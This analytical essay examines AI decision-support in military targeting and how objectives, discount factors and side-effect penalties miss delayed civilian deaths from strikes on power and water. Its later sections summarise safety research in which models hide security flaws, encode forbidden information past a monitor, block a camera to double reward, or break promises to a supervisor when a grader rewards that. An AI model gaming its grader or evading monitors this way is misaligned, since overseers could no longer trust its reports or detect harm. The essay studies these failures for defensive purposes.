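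Maven also includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A former Maven technology officer, quoted by CSIS, said these models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. Maven originally used Anthropic's Claude, but the Pentagon dropped it after the company insisted on limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had switched "months ago" and that its users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok. A test of how Claude handled lost services would therefore reveal little about Maven today.

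Some press claims go further than the official ones. BISI's *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems* states that Maven "reportedly" evaluates the legal grounds for a strike, a function that CSIS does not mention. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) states that the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If so, the new list cannot reflect illness caused by a water failure, because people would not yet have fallen ill.

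### NATO's version, Gospel and Lavender

NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). CSIS counts NATO allies among Maven's users but does not explain how their version differs from the American one. Neither account establishes whether the software helps staff assess the "higher order effects" that NATO doctrine mentions.

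Most information about Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems comes from journalists. They report that Gospel proposes buildings and other locations to attack, while Lavender uses surveillance data to produce names of suspected fighters. The Israeli military has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of approved targets. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from the reported uses that such systems increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets, which could leave people with little real part in the decision.

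*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) quotes an Israeli operator who told +972 Magazine that the army needed no special permission to bomb anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform, as long as no more than 20 civilians would die. If that is accurate, the limit covered people killed in the bombing but would not have covered a neighbour who died weeks later because the bomb had broken a water main.

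| System | What goes in | What comes out | Later harm | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Images, radar, signals, documents | Possible targets, ways of striking them | No forecast described | Pentagon officials, the manufacturer, researchers |
| Language models in Maven | Users' documents, detections from other software | Answers, patterns, suggested actions | No forecast described | A former official, the manufacturer |
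| NATO's version | No separate description | No separate description | Unknown | Researchers, who confirm the purchase |
| Gospel | Intelligence data | Locations | No forecast described | Journalists, legal scholars |
| Lavender | Surveillance data | Names | No forecast described | Journalists; the Israeli military disputes its role |

These entries cover only the accounts discussed here, and a classified function could exist without appearing in any of them.

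### What the record of strikes can show

There is little evidence about Maven's effect on civilians, even for direct harm. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The software may have improved since. The test only measured whether it could recognise an object such as a truck, and a system could correctly identify every substation in a country without containing any information about what the substations supply.

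American forces introduced Maven's image recognition in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm there and reports that harm increased. The increase alone does not show that AI was responsible, because the number or type of strikes could also have changed. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified.

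The military itself may not know whether AI was used in a particular strike. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to *‘We want to use it for everything’*, an investigation by The Independent and Airwars reprinted by Newswav, a US official had said that AI helped identify targets in that series of strikes, but Central Command later "did not know" whether it had played a part. Unless someone records which strikes used the software, nobody can find out whether those strikes harmed more or fewer civilians.

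The missile strike on the school in Minab, Iran, shows how old data can lead to a fatal mistake. Klare reports that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, American intelligence maps did not show that part of a former military base had become a school. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Whether or not AI helped select the school, software using the same maps would have made the same mistake. A map of the water system that left out a new pumping station would cause a similar mistake, but the deaths would come later and be much harder to trace to the map.

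### Two research prototypes

Academic researchers have built models that deal with proportionality more directly and, unlike the military systems, are open to inspection. *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, a 2025 conference paper by Maathuis and Scharringa, describes a model that combines a neural network with fuzzy logic, which lets a value be partly "low" and partly "high". The model applies if-then rules to the expected civilian harm and military advantage. Under one rule, an attack is "high disproportional" if injuries are low, deaths are high, civilian objects are damaged and the military advantage is very low. Training adjusts how the model turns numbers into categories such as "low" and "high".

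The researchers tested four variants:

| Possible answers | Psychological harm included? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional or disproportional | No | 0.72 |
| Proportional or disproportional | Yes | 0.64 |
| Proportional, or one of three degrees of disproportional | No | 0.61 |
| Proportional, or one of three degrees of disproportional | Yes | 0.68 |

An accuracy of 0.72 means that the model gave the expected answer in 72 per cent of cases. Maathuis and Scharringa do not describe the cases, report how many were proportional, or explain who decided the right answers. If 70 per cent were proportional, a program that always answered "proportional" would score 0.70. The results therefore do not show how well the model would judge a real strike.

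The model also needs someone else to estimate the harm. Maathuis and Scharringa write that such models should take account of "cascading effects", but they describe no variable for time or for loss of services. If the staff enter the 2 deaths from the standard estimate for the substation, the model will evaluate the attack as one that kills 2 people. The staff would have to estimate the roughly 100 later deaths themselves before the model could take them into account.

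*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, October 2025) presents a model that takes time into account, built as a formal vocabulary with rules for drawing conclusions. Users can label effects as short, medium or long term, and record how far they spread, how severe they are and how likely they are. The model covers only attacks on an enemy's AI systems.

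Maathuis and Cools demonstrated the model on one invented case, a cyberattack on an enemy decision-support system that shared its computing infrastructure with hospitals and emergency services. They set the duration to "short-term", so the demonstration did not test delayed harm. They entered a probability of harm of 0.81 and a severity of "severe", and the model recommended measures to reduce the harm, such as waiting until technicians could separate the civilian systems. This shows that the rules work as written, but not that 0.81 was a good estimate.

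The rule that produced this recommendation would work poorly for the substation. It calls for precautions only when the probability of severe harm is at least 75 per cent. The substation estimate gives a 10 per cent chance of an epidemic that kills 600 people, and a 40 per cent chance of either the epidemic or the long outage that kills 120, so the rule would not call for precautions. A rule that multiplied probability by severity would avoid this problem.

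### Geairon's argument for simulation, and its limits

In *Deciding under algorithms* (March 2026), independent legal researcher Yéelen Marie Geairon discusses what better forecasting could do, using the example of an attack on a substation that serves both military and civilian users. Geairon begins with how a commander would assess the attack without AI. Estimates of how long the blackout would last and how it would affect water and hospitals would be vague, leaving the commander wide discretion over what to count as foreseeable.

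Simulation could narrow that discretion. Electricity companies already use software to model how power flows through a grid, how one failure causes others and which services lose supply. Emergency planners use similar models for disasters. A military version could estimate how long an outage would last, which districts it would affect and what would happen to their water supply. The law would stay the same, but a commander who had seen those results could no longer treat the harm as unknowable. Geairon concludes that AI raises the level of diligence the law expects in practice.

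The civilian models make this plausible, but an attacker has less information than a civilian grid operator, who has current plans of the network and can telephone the engineers. The attacker has to work from satellite images, old documents and guesses about repairs. Geairon writes that some military tools already project indirect effects, but does not name one and acknowledges that their uses are "largely undocumented publicly". The argument is therefore better evidence of what such a tool could do than of what armed forces have.

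Geairon also warns that a simulation can hide the harm it is supposed to reveal. Databases rarely record improvised repairs, alternative networks or informal aid routes. Loss of schooling and community services is hard to measure, so a model may leave it out. The commander then sees a precise figure and may not realise that anything is missing.

Suppose a tool runs 1,000 simulations of the substation strike and reports an outage of 9 to 13 days. This narrow range is unreliable because every simulation assumes that the utility has a spare transformer. A 2019 inventory lists one, but the utility has since used it elsewhere. A call to the supplier might reveal the mistake, but running more simulations would not. The tool should therefore show how the forecast would change without a spare.

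### Dorsey's case against numbers

Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, doubts that more calculation will help. She argues that proportionality is a legal and moral judgement that depends on the circumstances, and that turning it into a number encourages commanders to stop making that judgement. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the limit used with the standard estimate. In her view, AI tools apply the same approach faster and to more strikes.

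She describes three ways this could go wrong. Commanders may trust the software too readily, which researchers call automation bias. They may stay close to the first figure they see even after learning something that should change it, which is called anchoring. And if they rely on the software long enough, they may lose the skill to make the judgement themselves.

These are good reasons not to let software decide whether an attack is proportionate. They count less against software that forecasts how many people will lose water or fall ill, because those are questions of fact. A commander who learns that about 100 people would probably die still has to decide whether that is excessive. Dorsey also writes that deterministic data processing cannot handle uncertainty, but a forecast can give a range. The projection of epidemic deaths in Gaza, for example, ran from 0 to 100,300.

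Unaided judgement also has a poor record on later harm. Examples include the bombing of Iraq's power system in 1991 and the gaps in knowledge of the civilian environment that Pentagon inspectors reported in 2026. If commanders rejected AI forecasts, they would still receive the standard estimate of 2 deaths and could anchor on it. Giving them a rough forecast that includes the pumps seems better than giving them an exact-looking one that omits them.

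Dorsey's warning about anchoring still applies to how staff present a forecast. An engineer and a doctor could write down their own estimates before seeing the software's. If they expect a three-month outage and the software predicts ten days, the staff should find out why the estimates differ before the commander sees either one.

### Whether owning a tool changes the duty

If a tool forecasts typhoid deaths and the commander reads the forecast, it is very hard to argue that those deaths were not reasonably foreseeable. Leaving the tool off shouldn't help the commander much either, because the duty to consult reasonably available specialists would, by the same reasoning, cover reliable software the force already has. Running it would be a feasible precaution if there were time.

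A forecast matters less when the tool that made it is unreliable. If a program predicts an epidemic after every strike, its prediction for the substation gives the commander little reason to expect one. The commander would still have to consider what the engineers and doctors know.

It is less clear whether a force must acquire such a tool, since experts at the ICRC's meeting disagreed about whether forces must employ the specialists. This gives forces a reason not to buy a good forecasting tool, because a force that has one may have to count deaths that a less well-equipped force could claim not to have foreseen. The tool's records could also help a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court, because a saved forecast of 600 deaths would be strong evidence of what the commander knew.

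The incentive not to buy forecasting software is real but limited. An attacker who wants to cut power to the headquarters already needs a model of the grid, and can use the same model to work out which pumps would stop. After Iraq, any commander should know even without software that a long power cut can stop a city's water supply. A force without a forecast may also choose the substation over a less harmful target by mistake, and would then lose support even if no court ever examined the decision.

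A force might buy a tool that usually predicts little civilian harm. Its commanders could then cite a low forecast as proof that they had acted reasonably. The only way to tell whether the tool is accurate is to compare its forecasts with what happened after earlier strikes.

### Faster targeting and later harm

In their November 2026 report, McAvoy and colleagues treat damage to infrastructure as one trend and faster, less carefully checked strikes on a wider range of targets as another. These trends reinforce each other when a fast targeting process is used on a power grid, because identifying a substation takes less time than finding out what it supplies.

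The reported gains in speed are large, but the figures come mainly from people who value speed. CSIS reports that a 20-person targeting cell using Maven in exercises matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, a newsletter essay by benvanroo, reports that a senior targeting officer could process 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Other staff may have spent longer on each file beforehand, but 45 seconds is too little time to notice that a file omits the water supply.

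RTÉ reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people will always make the final decisions and that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Even if both statements are true, human review of targets could get worse. Staff could spend the time saved on questions software handles badly, such as whether a waterworks has fuel for its generator, or they could use it to attack more targets.

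Having engineers assess only the targets that supply a civilian service would keep some of the speed. The 13,000 targets struck in Iran in 38 days come to about 340 a day. If one in 20 supplied a civilian service and an engineer needed four hours to assess each of those, the work would take about 68 hours a day, or nine engineers working eight-hour shifts. Moving targets, such as missile launchers, rarely provide civilian services, so most of the delay would fall on fixed sites like the substation, which will still be there after the assessment.

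Someone would first have to pick out the one target in 20, and software could help with that if it had data on what each site supplies. But the Pentagon has cut the civilian-protection staff who might do the rest of the work and developed an AI assistant to speed it up, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The Pentagon also scrapped its records database, which an assistant cannot replace by processing reports faster.

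Speed also makes it easier for separate strikes to disable a shared system together. Suppose a city has four substations and needs any two to keep its water running. Three teams each propose to attack a different one on the same morning. Each team finds that three would remain, which is enough, so all three strikes go ahead and leave the city with one substation, too few to keep the water running. Recounting the working substations after every strike would not have prevented this, because the teams approved all three strikes before the first one took place.

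To avoid this, staff need to treat every approved target as already destroyed when they assess the next one. Software is well suited to this because ten proposed strikes on one grid form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, far more than a person could check in a busy morning. Palantir's documents describe Maven as giving users a shared, live picture of the battlefield, so it may already hold much of the necessary information. It would also need to include allies' strikes, which in Iran would have meant Israel's as well as America's.

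### Questions for a reviewer

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask Pentagon officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. A legal adviser or inspector reviewing a particular tool needs to ask more technical questions and should request evidence for each answer.

1. What is its time horizon? A tool that stops counting after three days would miss nearly all the deaths in the substation example. Stanley says the Pentagon is already working on its own supply chains for fights of 90, 120 and 180 days, so it is used to planning that far ahead.
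2. What is its unit of analysis? It might assess one strike, all the strikes on a target list or everything that has happened to the city's water supply since the war began. Only the last would reveal that earlier attacks had used up the spare capacity.
3. Which kinds of harm does it estimate, and what does it display for the others? "Later deaths: not assessed" is a warning, while "0" or a blank space could mislead a commander.
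4. Which outcomes has anyone checked it against? Agreement with experts' opinions or with another simulation is weak evidence. The best test compares its forecasts with measured outages, illness and excess deaths after strikes that its developers did not use to build it.
5. How old are its data, and what is missing? The reviewer could pick ten pumping stations and ask local engineers whether the tool has the right power source and backup supply for each.
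6. How does it handle unlikely disasters? A 10 per cent chance of 600 deaths should remain visible even if the most likely outcome is 10.
7. Does the test apply to the current version? A new language model, a new data source or a different country could make old results useless.
8. How long do people have to review its output, and how often do they reject it? If reviewers approve 99 per cent of recommendations in under a minute each, the manufacturer should have to show that the recommendations are that good.
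9. Can an investigator reconstruct its part in a particular strike? The record should include the version of the software, the data it used, what the commander saw and any changes the staff made. Without that record, Central Command could not tell al-Rawi's family whether AI had helped select the target of the strike that killed him.

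## Writing delayed harm into an AI system's objective

Designers set a targeting tool's time horizon when they write its objective, the formula that scores each option. If the system ranks options by score, anything the formula omits has no effect on the ranking. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes Amodei and colleagues' 2016 point that an objective covering one aspect of the world "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". A system with such an objective might cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

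In the earlier example, a direct strike on the headquarters would kill 15 civilians, while a strike on the substation would kill 2 at the site and an average of 102 later. A system might give either strike 200 points for disabling the headquarters and subtract one point for each civilian death its formula counts. The law sets no such exchange rate, and the points only illustrate how the ranking works. If the formula counts only deaths at the site, the substation strike scores 198 and the direct strike 185. If it also counts later deaths, the substation strike's score falls to 96 and the ranking reverses.

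### Horizons and discount factors

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The usual objective adds up the rewards over time:

score = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … up to step T

The reward at the first step is r₀, the reward at the next is r₁, and so on. The system counts no rewards after the time horizon, T. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. If each expected death counts as a reward of −1 on the day it happens, setting either T or γ too low can remove most of the later deaths from the score.

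A system with a three-day horizon would count the 2 direct deaths but only about 2.5 of the 102 later ones, even if those were spread evenly over each scenario. The actual count would be lower, because the city's tanks still hold some water and infections take time to kill.

A discount factor of 0.99 per day has a large effect over several months. Suppose the deaths in the three scenarios fall on average at days 15, 60 and 90. A death then counts as 0.86, 0.55 or 0.40 of an immediate one, with the epidemic discounted the most because it lasts the longest. Applying those weights to the 6, 36 and 60 deaths that the scenarios contribute to the average gives 5.2 + 19.7 + 24.3, or about 49.

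A worse mistake is easy to make when the formula discounts per decision instead of per day. If the system makes 100 decisions a day, 90 days is 9,000 steps, and a factor of 0.999 per decision reduces a death on day 90 to about 0.0001 of its weight, even though 0.999 looks like a milder discount than 0.99. The 102 later deaths would count as about 1.4. To match 0.99 per day, the designers would need a factor of about 0.9999 per decision, and they would have to change it whenever the system got faster. At 1,000 decisions a day, a factor of 0.999 would reduce a death the next day to 37 per cent of its weight.

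| Treatment of later deaths | Later deaths counted | Substation's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | 198 | Substation |
| Three-day horizon | At most 2.5 | About 196 | Substation |
| 0.999 per decision, 100 decisions a day | 1.4 | About 197 | Substation |
| 0.99 per day | 49 | 149 | Direct strike |
| 180 days, no discount | 102 | 96 | Direct strike |

The factor of 0.99 per day gives the right ranking here only because the two options are so far apart. If the direct strike killed 60 people, it would score 140, and the system would choose the substation strike, which would score 149 but kill 104.

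Engineers have practical reasons for discounting that are unrelated to the value of later lives. Turner and colleagues found in one test that performance fell as the discount factor approached 1, because the system needed more experience to learn the values of distant outcomes. This difficulty is a reason to give the system better forecasts, but it doesn't make a death in the third month less important.

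The obvious fix, a 180-day horizon with no discount, would still ignore deaths from day 181 onward, so the system would favour an option that merely delayed an epidemic until then. A longer horizon also gives the system no new information. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) tested language models that plan by imagining the results of their actions in a simulated household, and found that much of the benefit came from restating what the model already knew. A system will not learn whether the utility has a spare transformer by imagining six months of events in the city.

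Specifying how the harm would arise helps the system account for it. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a system that sends people suggestions to exercise. Too many suggestions, or badly timed ones, may make people find the system less useful, which may reduce their activity weeks later. The designers drew these steps as a causal graph and used it to help the system count the delayed harm as well as the immediate benefit. A graph for the substation would run from power to pumps to water to illness. The system would still miss any route the designers forgot to draw, such as the one from the power cut to dialysis patients.

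### Penalties and limits

Designers can also multiply the harm by a weight, often written λ, before subtracting it. A larger weight makes the system more cautious about the deaths the formula counts, but it does not add the deaths the formula omits. With a three-day horizon and a weight of 10, the direct strike loses 150 points for its 15 deaths, while the substation strike loses about 45 for the deaths expected within three days. The larger weight therefore pushes the system more strongly towards the substation strike, which kills more people once later deaths are included.

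Even with complete data, the right weight is hard to choose. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) reports simulated drug trials in which a system looks for the highest tolerable dose. Removing the penalty for toxic reactions raised the system's accuracy from 56 per cent to about 60, but it also raised the share of unsafe patients from about 18 per cent to between 32 and 36. *RLVP* (2026) describes the opposite problem, an "inaction trap" in which task success fell to zero in every run when training used a penalty and no reward for finishing the task. A targeting tool in that state would harm nobody, but officers would soon stop using it and return to the standard estimate of 2 deaths.

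With any fixed weight, enough military value can outweigh any number of deaths. A hard limit prevents that, but its effect depends on which figure it applies to. As before, a limit of 200 deaths allows the strike on the substation if it applies to the average, and rules it out if it applies to the worst scenario. It also allows the strike if it applies to the number that the staff are 90 per cent sure deaths will not exceed, which is 122. Even a limit on the worst scenario would allow the strike if the staff left the epidemic off their list of scenarios.

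A limit gives the system no reason to do better once an option has passed, so options that would kill 5 and 199 people are equally acceptable if both pass. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) add that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the system must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general rule. For example, a robot that may never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette. Limits therefore suit rules that apply without any weighing, such as the ban on starving civilians, though software can't judge an attacker's purpose. A penalty can then favour the less harmful of the remaining options.

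### Side-effect penalties and their baselines

Researchers developed side-effect penalties so that designers would not have to list every kind of damage in advance. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how many future states an action makes harder or impossible to reach. In one test, a system has to move a box out of its way. Pushing the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, rules out more states than pushing it sideways, so the system takes the longer route and pushes it sideways.

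Turner and colleagues generalised this idea as attainable utility preservation. They gave the system a set of extra goals and penalised any change in its ability to achieve them:

penalty = the sum, over the extra goals, of |value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|

Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in small grid worlds (simulated environments made of squares). So the goals didn't have to describe the damage that the designers wanted to prevent.

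Both methods compare the world after an action with a baseline, and whether they detect delayed harm depends on the baseline chosen. If the baseline is the starting state of the world, the system tries to prevent changes that it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt restaurant where the system takes a dish off the belt to stop a customer eating it. If the baseline is a world in which the system never acted, the system may undo its own good work. For example, it may rescue a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the system had done nothing.

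Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems but misses delayed effects. When the system puts a vase on the belt, the vase is intact at the next step, so there is little to penalise. By the time the vase breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. Similarly, an hour after the strike on the substation, the tanks would still hold water and nobody would be ill. In the sixth week, people would be dying of typhoid whatever the system did that day, so it would incur no penalty for their deaths.

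The remedy is to simulate what would happen after the action and after doing nothing, and compare the two futures. Turner and colleagues had their planning systems simulate nine steps ahead. A version without this simulation failed a test in which it could disable its own off-switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, that version would receive a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, instead of 250. Krakovna and colleagues note that comparing the futures at only one later moment misses anything that happens afterwards, so they add up the differences at every later step, with a discount. The designer therefore still has to choose a horizon or discount factor, and can make the same mistakes with it.

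Later researchers have applied the idea to more capable systems. *Learning to Undo* (2025) penalizes each action based on how reversible it seems. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two methods for language models that use software tools. One tries out risky actions on simulated tools, and the other blocks actions that are hard to reverse. But reversibility is a poor guide to delayed harm. Cutting a city's power may look reversible because engineers can restore it, although restoring it does not undo the deaths the outage caused.

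Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the extra goals with scores from a group of reviewers, which can be smaller AI models. They also adjust the weight of the penalty as results come in:

new weight = old weight + step size × (observed harm − target)

The penalty's weight rises after a harmful action and falls after a safe one. In a test on 300 software problems, a stronger model had instructions to hide security flaws in about half of its most thorough solutions. Without the penalty, 55 per cent of the chosen solutions contained a flaw. With the penalty set to a target of 5 per cent, 5.0 per cent did, but the share of problems solved fell from 29 to 14.3 per cent.

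The method also works when results arrive late, but it works slowly. The guaranteed limit on the harm rate includes an extra term, which is roughly the longest delay, counted in decisions, divided by the number of decisions so far. At 100 decisions a day, a 90-day delay is 9,000 decisions, and reducing the extra term to 5 percentage points would take 180,000 decisions, or nearly five years. A war may well end before the weight has settled. Overman and Bayati also warn that their method controls a long-run average and is less suited to very rare catastrophes. An epidemic that kills 600 people is the sort of event that the average would hide.

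### Harm compared with what would have happened

A formula that subtracts deaths also has to specify which deaths the strike caused. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action:

harm = the expected value of max(0, well-being under the default − actual well-being)

The "max" means that a benefit to one person can't cancel a harm to another. Richens and colleagues show why this matters by comparing two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent of patients alive, but the first harms nobody, while half of those killed by the second, or 10 per cent of all patients, would have recovered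 without it.

Excess deaths, the measure used for the substation, are a net figure like the 80 per cent. If deaths in the city rose from 200 to 210 in a month, the strike might have killed 10 people, or it might have killed 30 and prevented 20 other deaths, perhaps by closing factories and stopping traffic. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs a causal model of who would have died from what, and in a foreign city much of that model would be guesswork.

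Richens and colleagues then subtract this harm, multiplied by a weight, from the ordinary score. In a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, a slightly lower dose reduced harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in circumstances, even after retraining. They don't show how likely such a change is, but their result means that a system's good behaviour in one city is weak evidence of how it will behave in another where people die for different reasons.

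Their definition gives a sensible answer in the earlier example of an outage and an embargo. If the default is no strike, with the embargo still in place, then under the definition the strike harms 90 people, the same 90 the attacker should count.

The comparison works less well when something else would have caused the same deaths. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. Under a simple comparison, the drone did no harm, because the refugees would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees, and ask whether they would have lived without the bombing. They would have, so the drone harmed them. Richens and colleagues can reach the same answer with a more general definition that follows particular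 causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this definition leaves the analyst too free to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* sometimes identifies harm where there is none and is impractical for all but simple models.

For the substation, the simple comparison is the right place to start, because a commander needs to know how many deaths the decision would add. But it misses deaths if two allied systems each plan to hit the substation on the same day. Each system compares its own strike with a world in which the other goes ahead, so each attributes no later deaths to its own strike, even though about 102 people would die on average. The designers should make the systems assess the two strikes as one decision, against a default in which neither happens.

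The choice of default can also hide harm. Beckers and colleagues point out that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, a doctor who gives a drug as the default action causes no harm, even if the patient has a terrible reaction to it. If the designers of a targeting tool made "follow the standard procedure" the default, every strike that followed the procedure would count as harmless.

### Putting the foresight in the approval

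Extending a system's horizon to count later deaths also gives it more room to plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. They worry that a capable system may find plans that its overseers don't understand and therefore can't recognise as harmful. For example, a targeting system trained for six months on recorded civilian deaths might learn that fewer deaths appear in the record after a city loses its telephone network. Each recommendation could look reasonable while the record became less and less accurate.

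Farquhar and colleagues propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards the system only for its current action, as if the discount factor were 0. An overseer considers the longer-term consequences and includes that judgement in the immediate reward:

reward = immediate result + overseer's approval of the action's likely consequences

The system can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing by preparing a trick that would benefit it later.

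They compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor code then passed. The model trained with the short-sighted method earned a lower measured score but did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve them. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the data, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, but the short-sighted version did not learn to do this.

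The last setting was a grid world in which a system was meant to push one block into a hole while a camera monitored it. By blocking the camera, the system could push in two blocks and collect double the reward. Systems with longer planning horizons were more likely to do this. Using the released data for a neural-network version, Heath (2026) confirms in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases and the new method in none.

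The protection works only if approval doesn't depend on actual results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a loan decision turned out, the model went back to encoding nationality. This is a problem for delayed harm, because records of what happened after earlier strikes are the best way to improve a forecast. A force could use those records to correct its engineers' and doctors' forecasts in general, but it shouldn't reward the system based on the results of its own recommendation.

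Good approval is also hard to automate. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one and saw no cheating, but the system did what its designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. The training runs were very short, so longer ones might close much of that gap. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method will miss brilliant plans that no overseer would have approved. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could probably still detect and correct cheating by those systems.

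For targeting, a more basic problem is the size of each step. The method doesn't prevent cheating within a single action, so Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. But a recommendation to strike the substation is one step, and it could kill 600 people. Short-sighted training could stop a system from preparing a trick over several weeks, but the overseer would still have to judge that recommendation correctly.

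### Learning to satisfy the estimator

Any of these designs needs a harm estimator, whether it is a model, a formula or a panel of experts. Ranking options by its estimates makes the estimate for the option ranked least harmful less reliable, even without deliberate gaming. Suppose ten possible strikes would each kill 100 people later, and the estimator independently has a one in five chance of estimating 30 deaths for each strike. The chance that at least one strike gets the low figure is about 89 per cent, and the system would rank that strike as the least harmful. Unbiased errors cause the same problem, because the lowest estimates tend to be too low.

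Training can make this worse, because the system can learn where the estimator goes wrong. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether language models follow what they believe their grader rewards when users or developers want something else. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers, so a harm estimator used in training would be one.

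Asking a model about its motives is unreliable, so the researchers changed its beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while the leadership of OpenAI, the model's developer, wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a programming task.

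The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more than the early version's on what it believed would earn a reward.

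These were programming tasks, and the increase during training was smaller or uncertain in some of the other tests. The results show why a good score from the estimator would be weak evidence of low harm, although they don't show that a targeting system would behave in the same way. Suppose the estimator counts only the illnesses that clinics report. A system that had learned to lower the estimate would favour strikes in places with few working clinics, and the estimated harm would fall while the real harm rose.

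Correcting the system each time someone notices a mistake may not help for long. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may change only the model's predictions of what its grader rewards, and that a model with the right aims can look identical to one that aims only for a high grade. The designers should therefore keep a second estimator, built from different data, that they never use in training. If the estimator used in training predicts much less harm from the system's recommendations than the second one does, the system has probably learned to exploit the first estimator's errors.

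### Ranking targets or forecasting harm

Many of these problems are less severe if the AI only forecasts harm. A system that ranks targets has to combine military value and civilian deaths in one score, so its designers must decide how much weight to give each death months before anyone knows the circumstances. A forecasting system can report the three scenarios with their probabilities and leave the commander to decide whether the harm is excessive. The designers can reward the system for accuracy alone, so recommending a strike earns no reward. An engineer can also find an error more easily in a forecast of a two-week outage than in a score of 149.

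Forecasting systems can still do harm. If training rewards a system for forecasts that commanders accept, it may learn to give low ones. It can also mislead an expert who would have been right without it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) measures this second kind of harm and shows how to keep it below a limit set by the user. Suppose an engineer correctly predicts 70 outages out of 100 alone and 80 with the tool. If the tool corrected 15 of her mistakes but led her to change 5 correct answers to wrong ones, it did harm in 5 per cent of cases even though her overall accuracy improved. Those 5 could include the longest outages, so a reviewer should check them individually.

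Staff can also turn a forecasting system into a ranking system by sorting a long list of targets by predicted deaths and starting with the lowest. The top of the list would then include many targets whose harm the system had underestimated. Staff should get a second, independent estimate before relying on the forecast for a target they picked this way.

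## Training and testing AI on harm that arrives months later

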